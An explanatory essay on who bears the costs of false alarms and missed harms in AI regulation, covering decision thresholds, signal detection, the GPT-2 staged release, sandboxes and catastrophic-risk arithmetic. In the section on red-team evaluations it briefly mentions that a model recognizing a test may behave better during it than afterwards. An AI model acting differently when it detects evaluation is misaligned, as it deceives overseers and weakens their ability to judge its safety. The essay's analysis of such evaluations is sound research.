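# Who bears the cost of false alarms and missed harms in AI safety policy

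## What counts as a false alarm and a missed harm

AI safety policy consists of the laws, licences, standards and company commitments meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of it has to work before anyone knows which systems are dangerous, so it leads to two kinds of error. A false alarm happens when a rule burdens a model, firm or activity that would not have caused the harm the rule exists to prevent. A missed harm happens when a rule, or the lack of one, allows a model or activity that does cause it. Given the same evidence, a stricter rule usually means fewer missed harms and more false alarms. Much of the dispute over AI regulation is about which error is worse and who should bear the consequences.

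The disputed rules mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Nobody can tell from a model's design how dangerous it is, so lawmakers often use training compute as a stand-in. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Once a developer has published these parameters, it cannot recall the copies, whereas it could still change or withdraw a model whose parameters it had kept private.

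When evidence is thin, the default determines whether an activity is allowed. A precautionary default restricts an activity until someone shows that it is safe enough, and a permissive default allows it until someone shows that it is harmful enough. Each default places the burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence, on one side, and that side loses if it fails to do so. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay in favour of the permissive default, describes precaution as treating innovation as "guilty until proven innocent", but accepts it for autonomous weapons.

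The precautionary principle also varies widely in strength. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, counts more than twenty definitions. The 1992 Rio Declaration states only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, and it does not assign the burden of proof. The 1998 Wingspread Statement puts that burden on whoever proposes the activity. A stricter version keeps the restriction until science shows that the damage will not occur, which, read literally, requires 100% certainty. Objections to that requirement do not apply to the Rio version.

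### The table of decisions and outcomes

The starting hypothesis is that the activity is harmless. This hypothesis is either true or false, and a rule either restricts the activity or allows it.

| | The activity is harmless | The activity causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule burdens it** | False alarm | Correct restriction |
| **The rule lets it through** | Correct permission | Missed harm |

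In statistics, rejecting a true starting hypothesis is a type I error, or false positive, and failing to reject a false one is a type II error, or false negative. In these terms, a false alarm is a type I error and a missed harm is a type II error. Kaivanto uses the labels this way for AI. Manne's *Error Costs in Digital Markets* (2020) does the same for competition law, where a false positive means condemning beneficial conduct.

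Drug regulation often reverses the type I and type II labels, because a clinical trial starts from the hypothesis that the drug does not work. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) therefore calls approving an ineffective drug a type I error and rejecting an effective one a type II error. Chaudhuri and Lo likewise call the approval of an ineffective therapy a false positive. But *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims* (Williams, 2018), an opinion column about the US drug regulator, calls the rejection of a good drug a type I error. So a complaint that an agency "worries too much about type I errors" could mean that it is too strict or too lax, depending on the writer's starting hypothesis.

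### Three different mistakes

People who complain that a safety rule is mistaken may mean quite different things, and the repairs differ too.

Sometimes the hazard does not exist. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now generally agree that it does not have this effect in humans, as Hansen and Tickner recount in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The rule had to be removed because better drafting could not have fixed it.

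Sometimes a rule addresses a real hazard but covers a model that doesn't pose it. Suppose legislators fear that a very capable model could help an amateur make a pathogen, so they impose duties on every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Those duties would also apply to a huge model that only forecasts the weather and could not help anyone make a pathogen. In this case, legislators should keep the rule but change which models it covers.

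Sometimes a model is dangerous but the precaution doesn't work. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and held back the weights for later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. To the extent that people used them to do harm, this was a missed harm rather than a false alarm, with the added burden of the precaution.

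A single rule can produce both a false alarm and a missed harm. The Technology Liberation Front essay points out that precautionary regulation may cover problems that never develop and miss ones that nobody foresaw.

### How often, how costly, and who pays

How often an error occurs is a poor guide to its cost. Suppose a rule applies to 1,000 models, of which 10 would cause harm. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases that are in fact harmful, is 1%. The regulator's test catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 990, so it produces 99 false alarms and one missed harm. If each false alarm means a fortnight of paperwork and the missed harm would shut down a hospital network, the rule may be worth having. If each false alarm gets a product cancelled and the missed harm is a wave of spam, it probably isn't. The formula for when to intervene uses the cost ratio, which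 is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a missed harm.

Errors also differ in incidence, meaning who ends up bearing a cost, as opposed to who is legally charged with it. The costs of the American swine flu campaign of 1976 are unusually well documented. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and set out to vaccinate the whole population, but the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner put federal spending on the programme at over $100 million, with about $24 million more from state and local agencies and $83 million in later indemnities. By mid-December 1976 the authorities also had reports of 107 cases of a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among the vaccinated. A tally of errors would count all this as one false alarm, although taxpayers bore most of the financial cost and some of the people the campaign set out to protect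 suffered harm to their health.

### GPT-2: unnecessary, or did it work?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs, and declined to release it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment, and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It then released larger versions in May, August and November, a practice known as staged release. No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, but one can still ask whether releasing it would have caused the harms the company feared.

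When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. That result is equally consistent with the model having posed little risk and with the precaution having prevented misuse.

Some evidence supports the second. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the nine months. Four outside research institutions studied how convincing the model's text was, how to detect it and how people might abuse it. In Cornell University's survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, which suggested that the last step of the release would add little danger. The Middlebury Institute, a partner that studies terrorism, showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, so the hazard was real. The evidence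 on actual misuse was thinner. OpenAI was assessing its own release, mainly by watching public forums. It found some talk of misuse from people with little technical skill, and conceded that it could not see much of what states or sophisticated criminals might be doing.

The staged release of GPT-2 was probably a false alarm about that model, although the hazard was real. The evidence comes from what happened after November 2019, when anyone could download the full model. Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later moved to its rival Anthropic. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) looked back after five years and concluded that every misuse on the list did happen, but mostly with far better systems that came much later, and with less effect than OpenAI had expected. This evidence is imperfect because the public had had nine months' warning by November. Clark's essay also argues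 against licensing AI developers, a conclusion that suits Clark's employer, but the admission about GPT-2 goes against Clark's own earlier judgement.

Withholding GPT-2 was also only partly effective, since by August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. Clark suspects that the decision provoked some people to copy the model to prove OpenAI wrong. One independent researcher who had replicated it planned to publish his version in defiance, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Clark estimates that training such a model cost perhaps $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024, both deliberately generous figures, and he doubts that anyone can control a technology that gets so cheap so fast.

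An unnecessary precaution can still be reasonable, and this one did fairly little harm. Researchers waited up to nine months for a model they wanted to check or build on. OpenAI's reputation suffered because many machine-learning researchers suspected a publicity stunt, and EFF, a digital-rights organisation, objected to hints of danger without evidence to back them up. CSET recalls that policy specialists, by contrast, welcomed an effort to build norms for publishing risky research "even if this particular work was not especially risky". Clark defended the decision similarly, telling MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to start making some. The table has no cell for this kind of benefit because it goes to later decisions. It offsets some of the harm from the false alarm but doesn't make the restriction correct.

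### A disclosure duty on a harmless model

Suppose a law requires the developer of a large model to publish an account of the dangers it tested for. If the model proves harmless and nobody delayed its release, it is not obvious that anything went wrong.

It is still a false alarm by the definition, because the rule burdened a model that would not have caused the harm. The saccharin label is a close parallel. Hansen and Tickner count labelling requirements and bans as regulatory measures, but not decisions to study a risk further. They class the saccharin label as a genuine false positive, but add that it was not unjustified at the time, because nobody could have known that the result in rats would not carry over to people. A disclosure duty is harder to classify because it has features of both a label and a study. Part of its purpose is to find out whether the model is dangerous, and everyone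 hopes for a clean result.

It makes sense to count a report on a harmless model as a false alarm and then ask what it cost. As Kaivanto argues, the cost of a mistaken intervention depends on the particular intervention. A critic who only counts such reports can make a small burden look enormous, and a defender can understate the burden by calling the reports mere paperwork. Writing a report is largely a fixed compliance cost that does not grow with the firm's sales, so the same report weighs more on a start-up than on a large firm.

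### Errors that leave no trace

Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms. They collected 88 cases from health and environmental policy that somebody had called regulatory false positives, then checked whether the authorities had acted and whether there is now at least "high confidence", 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met both criteria: saccharin, swine flu, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including the destruction of the ozone layer, and in another third the science was unsettled. They conclude that false positives are rare compared with missed harms.

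This is good evidence that people who complain of over-regulation pad their lists, but much weaker evidence about how common false alarms are. The test drops every unresolved case, and Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other definitions could change the number. Four out of 88 is also not an error rate for regulation, because the 88 cases were collected from complaints, and nobody complains on behalf of a product that was never built.

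Critics of drug regulation have pressed that last point hardest. The Cato Institute (2016), a libertarian think tank, calls wrongly withheld approvals "usually a media non-event" and says manufacturers hesitate to antagonise the regulator. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* makes an exception for AIDS patients, who organised and made themselves heard. Most people who would have benefited from a withheld product never learn that they lost anything, whereas a missed harm usually has identifiable victims, and officials have to answer for them.

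That ought to push officials towards strictness, but other pressures push them towards leniency. Hansen and Tickner note that an agency which acknowledges a hazard must then do something about it, often against an industry ready to accuse it of hysteria, and that some industry groups allege over-regulation as a deliberate strategy. A large company can publicise its own burdens, but the losses of a firm that never got started are more likely to be overlooked.

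Missed harms also go uncounted when they are slow or spread thin, or when the people responsible are good at hiding. People then mistake the absence of evidence for evidence of safety. Correct restrictions are the hardest to recognize, because a prevented disaster leaves no trace. Whether a rule worked or nobody needed it, the record shows some burdens and no catastrophe. There is some evidence about GPT-2 only because OpenAI eventually lifted its own restriction. Where a restriction stays in force, the best available evidence is indirect, such as tests of what the model can do or the experience of places without the rule.

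### Who stands to lose

These costs fall on four overlapping groups. Incumbents are developers established in the market, and entrants are developers trying to enter it or grow. Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters and may be incumbents or entrants. The public means customers and everyone else.

A false alarm takes up an incumbent's time and staff, but the incumbent can usually afford the expense and may even gain overall if the same rule keeps out a rival. A missed harm can expose it to lawsuits and drive away customers. A false alarm can put an entrant out of business, because an entrant has to pay fixed costs before it has any sales. Entrants can also suffer from missed harms they had no part in, when legislators respond to somebody else's accident with rules for the whole industry.

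Open-weight developers cannot monitor how people use copies of their models, so a mistaken requirement to do so may amount to a ban, which would also hurt the researchers and small firms that build on those models. If a released model does turn out to be dangerous, the developer cannot withdraw it. False alarms can hurt the public by raising prices or keeping products off the market, while missed harms can injure people, including some who never used the model.

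## How the costs of the two errors decide when to intervene

The usual way to choose between restricting a model and allowing it is to compare the expected cost of each. Let p be the probability that the model would cause the harm, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed harm.

Restricting the model is a mistake only if the model is harmless, so the expected cost of restriction is (1 − p) × C_FP. Allowing it is a mistake only if it is harmful, which gives an expected cost of p × C_FN. Restriction is the cheaper choice when the second amount is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

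p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false alarm and a missed harm cost the same, the regulator should restrict the model once harm is more likely than not. If a missed harm costs 100 times as much, the threshold drops to 1/101, or about 1%, so it makes sense to restrict even a model that is 98% likely to be harmless. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same formula in computer security to decide when software should pass a suspicious event to a human analyst.

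The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how much worse a missed harm must be than a false alarm to justify restriction. For someone who puts the probability of harm at 5%, it must be more than 19 times as bad. Judging whether the real multiple is above or below 19 is often easier than estimating it exactly.

This simple version assumes that correct decisions cost nothing and that restrictions always work. Kaivanto drops both assumptions by comparing two differences: how much more it costs to restrict a harmless model than to leave it alone, and how much more it costs to allow a harmful model than to restrict it. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a missed harm costs 100, but the restriction would prevent only half the damage. Restricting a harmful model then saves 50, so the cost ratio becomes 1 to 50 and the threshold rises from about 1% to about 2%. If the restriction would prevent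 none of the damage, it is not worth its cost, however severe the harm.

Precautions can also create new hazards. Kaivanto gives the example of CFCs, the refrigerants that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer. Some substitutes proved toxic in animal tests, and they could cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Side effects like these occur whether or not the original fear was right, so they increase the harm from a false alarm and reduce the benefit of a correct restriction.

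A ban and a reporting duty therefore have different thresholds, because they cost different amounts and prevent different amounts of harm.

### Adding a base rate and an imperfect test

A regulator rarely starts with the probability that a particular model is harmful. At best, the regulator has a base rate of harm for models of that kind and an imperfect test for telling harmful models from harmless ones. Kaivanto combines the two using signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling a signal from noise.

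Each model gets a score on the test. Harmless models score 0 on average and harmful ones score higher, but the scores in each group follow a bell curve, so the groups overlap. The distance between the two averages in standard deviations, called d' ("d prime"), measures how well the test tells the groups apart. With d' = 0, the test is no better than a coin toss. A randomly chosen harmful model outscores a randomly chosen harmless one 76% of the time with d' = 1 and 92% of the time with d' = 2.

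The regulator picks a cutoff and restricts every model that scores above it, so a lower cutoff means a stricter rule. The trade-off curve, which statisticians call the ROC curve, plots the share of harmful models caught against the share of harmless models flagged, for every possible cutoff. A more powerful test has a higher curve, but the regulator still has to choose a point on it. The cutoff with the lowest expected cost is:

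cutoff = [ ln(cost ratio) + ln(harmless share / harmful share) + d'² / 2 ] / d'

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The first term lowers the cutoff when a missed harm costs more than a false alarm. The second term raises it when harmful models are rare, because otherwise nearly every model the rule flagged would be harmless. If the costs are equal and half of all models are harmful, both terms are zero and the cutoff lies halfway between the two averages.

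A tenfold change in the cost ratio moves the cutoff by the same amount as a tenfold change in the odds that a model is harmless. Kaivanto therefore objects to the common advice to ignore any risk below some fixed probability. The probability one can safely ignore depends on the costs of the two errors and on how good the test is.

### A worked example

In a set of 1,000 models with a base rate of 5%, 50 are harmful and 950 are harmless. If the test has d' = 1 and the cost ratio is 1 to 100, the three terms are −4.605, 2.944 and 0.5, which add up to a cutoff of about −1.16.

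The cutoff is well below the average score of a harmless model. It flags about 88% of the harmless models and 98% of the harmful ones, which produces 833 false alarms and 49 correct restrictions. About 94% of the alarms are false, but no other cutoff has a lower total cost.

The rule is so strict because each model has a 5% chance of being harmful before any test, which is already above the 1% threshold. The test can therefore only clear models, and it takes a very low score to bring the probability below 1%. A model that scores exactly −1.16 has a 1/101 probability of being harmful, so the cutoff agrees with the simple formula.

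The trade-off curve provides another check. At this cutoff, flagging one more percentage point of the harmless models would catch another 0.19 percentage points of the harmful ones. That means 9.5 more false alarms and 0.095 fewer missed harms. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed harm costs 100, the extra false alarms cost 9.5 and the avoided harms save 9.5, so moving the cutoff slightly in either direction gains nothing.

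The table compares this rule with some alternatives, using the same 1,000 models and the same costs.

| Rule | Harmless models flagged | Harmful models flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every model | 0% | 0% | 5,000 |
| Restrict every model | 100% | 100% | 950 |
| Best cutoff with d' = 1 (−1.16) | 88% | 98% | 910 |
| Best cutoff with d' = 2 (0.17) | 43% | 97% | 580 |
| 5% false-positive rate with d' = 1 (1.64) | 5% | 26% | 3,750 |
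| Best cutoff for a cost ratio of 1 to 1, with d' = 1 (3.44) | 0.03% | 0.7% | 4,960 |

The weak test saves only 40 compared with restricting every model, so if testing cost more than 0.04 per model, it would be cheaper to restrict them all without testing.

Scientists conventionally accept a 5% chance of a false positive, whatever the consequences. Applying that convention here would mean missing 37 of the 50 harmful models. Kaivanto describes the precautionary principle as a patch for this mismatch between scientific practice and the needs of policy.

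A better test mainly helps the developers of harmless models. With d' = 2, false alarms fall from 833 to 411, but missed harms rise from 0.8 to 1.7 on average, because the rule that minimizes total cost becomes more lenient as the test improves. The total cost falls a great deal, while the public ends up slightly worse off. Minimizing the total does not settle who should bear it, and a regulator who objected to this outcome could keep catching 98% of the harmful models and accept 536 false alarms, for a total cost of about 610.

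The cutoff also depends heavily on the base rate. If one model in 1,000 were harmful instead of one in 20, the same costs and weak test would give a cutoff of 2.80. The rule would flag about 0.3% of the harmless models and 4% of the harmful ones.

### Same facts, opposite rules

Now suppose that most of the damage from a missed harm falls on other people, so that a firm loses as much from a false alarm as from a missed harm, a private cost ratio of 1 to 1. With the same base rate and test, the firm would prefer a cutoff of about 3.44, which flags almost nothing.

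By society's count, the loss is about 4,960 under the firm's rule and 910 under the strict rule. By the firm's count, it is about 50 under the firm's rule and 830 under the strict rule. The two sides can agree about every fact and still want opposite rules because they count different losses. More research on the dangers of AI would not settle this kind of dispute, though making the firm pay for the harm might.

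Officials can have their own cost ratios too. An official who fears blame for missed harms might act as if a missed harm were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That official would prefer a cutoff of about −3.46, which would flag more than 99.9% of harmless models and make the test pointless.

### How much a clean safety test can prove

No one has measured d' for the dangers people worry about most, but *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean test result should shift a regulator's beliefs. It compares a risky model, which gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, with an acceptable one, which does so for one in 2,000. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the number in the public test set AdvBench, the odds that it is the risky one fall to 0.77 times what they were before the test.

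In the worked example, that would lower the probability from 5% to about 3.9%, still well above the 1% threshold. By Kaur's formula, reaching the threshold would take about 3,300 clean prompts, or about 330,000 if the risky model gave a harmful answer only once in 100,000 prompts.

Skilled attackers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed attack would then multiply the odds that a model is risky by 0.11, enough to lower a 5% probability to below 1%. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence about which kind is being tested, however high its success rate. Kaur chose these rates as an illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real attack. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better during it than afterwards, which would make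 a clean result weaker evidence that the model is acceptable.

### When to act at once and when to wait

Sometimes hardly any test result would change the decision. If the best cutoff is extremely low, nearly every model will score above it, and the regulator may as well restrict them now. If it is extremely high, the regulator may as well allow them all. Kaivanto identifies the first case with the weak precautionary principle and the second with a weak "innovation principle", under which regulators should count the loss of a useful innovation. Between these extremes, the evidence could change the decision, and Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

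The limits of that range depend on how much risk of a surprise the regulator will tolerate. Suppose the regulator acts at once if there is no more than a 1% chance that a test would reverse the decision. With a 5% base rate and d' = 1, immediate restriction then requires a cost ratio of about 1 to 315 or more extreme, and immediate permission requires a ratio no more extreme than about 1 to 2.7. The worked example, at 1 to 100, is in the waiting range because about 12% of models would pass the test, more than the 1% limit. With d' = 2, immediate restriction requires a ratio of about 1 to 14,000 or more extreme, since a better test is more worth waiting for.

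Under a "wait and monitor" policy, somebody still has to decide whether developers can release their AI models in the meantime. Developers bear the cost of the delay if they must hold their models back, and the public bears the risk if they can release them. The decision model doesn't determine which it should be.

At the other extreme, a test with no power (d' = 0) gives no reason to wait. Kaivanto uses this to explain polarization. People who don't trust the science treat d' as zero, so even a small imbalance in expected costs leads them to favour a complete ban or no restrictions.

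### Sandboxes and foundation models

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial, limited in time and scale, in which a firm tests a product, sometimes with temporary exemptions from the normal rules. Britain's financial regulator popularized the term in 2016, and by 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 sandboxes for financial technology in 57 countries. In 2024 the British medicines regulator opened one for medical devices that use AI. The EU's AI Act, as passed that year, required each member state to set up at least one AI sandbox by August 2026.

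In Kaivanto's model, a sandbox limits the damage from a missed harm. Suppose a small trial of a harmful product would cost 10 instead of 100, while refusing a trial to a harmless product would still cost 1. The threshold for restriction then rises to about 9%, so a product with a 5% chance of being harmful qualifies for the trial, though not for general release. During the trial, the regulator learns more about the costs and the firm can change its product.

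Kaivanto doubts that this can work for foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt to many different tasks. A regulator can list what might go wrong with a device that reads X-rays, but the uses of a foundation model are open-ended, and careless or malicious users will find some that neither the developer nor the regulator thought of. Without a list of uses, no one can estimate the costs of the two errors. Kaivanto would therefore put particular applications in a sandbox but not the underlying model.

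This argument applies to more than sandboxes. If nobody can estimate the cost of wrongly allowing a foundation model, comparing the costs of the two errors can't justify a ban or a general release either. Kaivanto acknowledges that some other theory might support sandboxes for foundation models. I think a more practical worry for a regulator would be whether a smaller trial really does less damage.

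Limiting the number of users reduces injuries from bad medical advice, but it doesn't contain the harm if a single user could cause a disaster or if someone steals a copy of the model.

### When a limited test release is worthwhile

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, are more favourable to sandboxes. Their model has two periods, one developer and a population of N households. Each user gains a benefit u from the product and suffers an expected harm I from using it. Each user also imposes an expected harm E on every household, as when a product helps to spread false information. Leaving aside the developer's own small share of the harm, immediate release to everyone is best if:

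u − I ≥ N × E

If the condition fails, a general release would do more harm than good on present evidence. A limited release may still be worthwhile, because the results could show that the product is safer than people feared. The test users cause some expected harm now, in return for a chance of releasing a good product to everyone later. Guerreiro and colleagues compare the two in a ratio, Λ:

Λ = (weight on the future / weight on the present) × (expected later gain per person / expected net harm per test user)

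If the results would lead the regulator to withdraw the product, the later gain counts as zero, so information can be valuable even when the average outlook is bad.

A larger trial is more likely to be informative, but each additional user adds less. The chance of learning something from m users is (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes learning certain and α is between 0 and 1. The best trial size, up to a maximum of κ, is:

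m = κ × (α × Λ × N/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

Suppose there are a million households, κ is 10,000, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.01. The best trial then has 2,500 users and a 50% chance of being informative. The trial is worth running despite the low ratio Λ because the whole population can benefit from what a few thousand users reveal. If Λ were half as large, the best trial would have 625 users.

In this model, when a general release is not worthwhile, some trial always is, provided that its results might change the decision. That conclusion depends on the generous assumptions that the first few users reveal a great deal, that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, and that setting up a trial costs nothing. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that with fixed costs, some products would be neither tested nor released. If a release is irreversible, the trial's results come too late to act on, so the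 regulator should allow the products that meet the first condition and forbid the rest.

An unregulated developer would release too much, because it ignores most of the harm to others and, in this model, is also more optimistic than society. Making it pay for the damage afterwards works if it agrees with the regulator about the risk. But a developer convinced that there will be no damage expects to pay nothing, and releases anyway. The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm it expects, but the right charge depends on what the developer privately believes, and developers could lower the charge by pretending to be worried.

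Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator cap the number of test users, then approve or withdraw the product. The regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe, since all of them would want to sell at least as much as the cap allows. They cite Anthropic's April 2026 release of its Claude Mythos model as an example of a voluntary limited release.

The case for the cap is weaker if the regulator, rather than the developer, is mistaken. The model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs and assumes developers are never more worried than society. An overcautious regulator would keep good products off the market, and this would be the best possible outcome in the model. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well where developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risks, and courts can make developers pay.

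### When nobody can estimate the probabilities

All these calculations depend on numerical estimates. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), for example, requires knowing both the costs and the prior probability to find the optimal cutoff. There is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a base rate, and Kaivanto concedes that opposing interest groups would contest nearly every number in the model.

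A rough estimate of the probability of harm is often enough. At a cost ratio of 1 to 100, the threshold is about 1%, so someone who puts the probability at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% should both favour restriction. The formula can't settle the decision when the plausible range includes the threshold, for example when informed people's estimates run from 0.1% to 10%. Picking a number in the middle only hides the disagreement. Uncertainty about costs causes the same problem, since a cost ratio between 1 to 10 and 1 to 1,000 puts the threshold anywhere from 9% to 0.1%.

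A regulator could instead ignore probabilities and avoid the worst outcome. If a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a missed harm causes a loss of 100, the regulator should always restrict, because the loss from restricting can never exceed 1. But by the same reasoning, the regulator would have to forbid almost any new technology that someone could link to a disaster, however far-fetched the link.

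Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, use worst-case reasoning more selectively. Their regulator doesn't know how a firm learns about the dangers of its technology, or exactly what the firm wants. Firms can learn by expanding the technology, which risks spreading something dangerous, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The regulator caps the speed of expansion at the rate it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. The cap changes as new evidence comes in.

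The firm may go more slowly than the limit. In the model, it always wants to expand at least as much as society does, so if it slows down because of something it has learned, society benefits too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), has a similar result for quotas, which can serve as the boundaries of a sandbox that grows or shrinks as the regulator becomes more or less confident.

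To calculate a speed limit, Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator must still start with a probability that the technology is dangerous. When there is no defensible estimate, the default determines whether the developer has to wait or the public bears the risk.

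## The arguments over which error costs more

If a missed harm costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, a regulator should restrict a model that has a 2% chance of causing harm. If it costs only 10 times as much, the regulator should allow the same model. Nobody can look up the right ratio, so each side has to argue for one. Advocates of precaution argue that a missed harm costs more because it may be permanent or enormous, it may fall on people who never agreed to the risk, and proof of the danger may come too late. Advocates of permission answer that lost benefits compound, that bad rules last longer than bad products, and that precautions cause harm too.

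### Harms that nobody can undo

A regulator who wrongly restricts a model can lift the restriction later, but cannot undo deaths or recall a virus that has spread. This gives the regulator a reason to wait even when a release looks worthwhile. Suppose a model would bring a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, with a 5% chance of danger. Releasing it now has an expected value of 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. If a year of study would reveal whether the model is dangerous but reduce the benefit to 9, waiting has an expected value of 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. But if the developer could reverse most of the damage, so that the loss was only 10, releasing the model now would have an expected value of 9 and be better than waiting.

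Acemoglu and Lensman extend this reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, many industries can switch to a new technology that raises productivity but may be open to disastrous misuse. Some industries that switch cannot switch back after a disaster. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it can be that the technology is safe, so the best policy is gradual adoption that usually speeds up over time. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology calls for slower adoption. Firms that don't pay for all the damage adopt it too quickly.

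False alarms can also do permanent harm, because lifting a restriction does not bring back people who died while it was in force. About 60 million people die each year. If a medical AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would allow 600,000 deaths. If the same technology might also cause a disaster killing 10 million people, a one-year delay would have to reduce the probability of that disaster by at least six percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it allowed.

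Waiting is also worthwhile only if the regulator learns something from it. In the first example, a year of waiting that revealed nothing would waste some of the benefit. If people learn about a technology mainly by using it, slow adoption also slows learning. Irreversibility matters only when the harm is serious. OpenAI could not take back GPT-2 after releasing the full model in November 2019, but little harm followed.

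### Very large harms and very small probabilities

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers believed that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Most experts who give such warnings hold that the stakes are too high to ignore the risk of extinction, even though its probability is unclear. They do not claim that extinction is likely.

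Economic growth could in principle compensate for some risk. Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates how much. In the simplest version of the model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society decides how long to run it before switching it off for good. Society should continue as long as:

v(c) < g / δ

g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life in multiples of a year's consumption. In this example g/δ is 10. Jones puts v(c) at about 6 in the United States today. v(c) rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from each extra dollar.

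The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold increase in consumption. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling as people get richer (a coefficient of 2 in the standard formula), society should stop after about four and a half years, accepting a risk of about 4%. Two people who agree about the growth and the danger could therefore disagree by a factor of eight about the acceptable risk.

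The best-known objection to arguments from vast harm is that they would justify any restriction. If a regulator values a life at $10 million, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, and removing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would be worth $80 million. Counting future generations would raise the figure enormously. Anyone can invent a story in which a new technology ends the world, and nobody can show that its probability is below one in a billion.

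This objection is convincing against far-fetched fears, but many people who worry about AI give probabilities of several per cent. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 5% can favour restriction without assuming astronomical harm, because the missed harm need only be more than 19 times as bad as the false alarm. That calculation assumes that the restriction would work. If a reporting duty would reduce the risk only from 5% to 4.9%, its benefit should be calculated from that reduction of a tenth of a percentage point, however terrible the disaster.

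A regulator who takes seriously a tiny chance that AI will cause extinction has no good reason to ignore a tiny chance that AI will prevent it, for example by helping scientists stop a pandemic. If that chance is one in a billion, losing it would cost $80 million by the same arithmetic.

### People who never agreed to the risk

Investors and customers accept some risk from a new product because they expect to gain from it, but a person who catches an engineered disease may never have heard of the model that helped create it. Suppose a product gives each of a million users a gain of 1 and each of a million other people an expected loss of 0.5. The total is positive, but half the people affected can only lose. Someone who considers this unfair might give the second group's losses extra weight, which would make a missed harm count for more.

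Neither the people harmed by an AI system nor the patients who miss a cure because of a mistaken ban agreed to bear that loss. People also often impose risks on strangers without their consent. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and society accepts this because nearly everyone benefits from roads and injured people can claim compensation. Lack of consent is a stronger argument when those conditions fail, for instance when the victims live in a country where nobody can use the product, or when the damage is more than any company could pay for. It is mainly an argument against leaving the decision to the developer, and it doesn't settle what a government representing both groups should do.

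### Proof that comes too late

The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses this example to show how a good record can lead engineers to neglect warnings. The nine successes were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because a shuttle with a 10% chance of disaster on each flight would still have a 39% chance of completing nine in a row. Similarly, a technology with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would probably go ten years without one.

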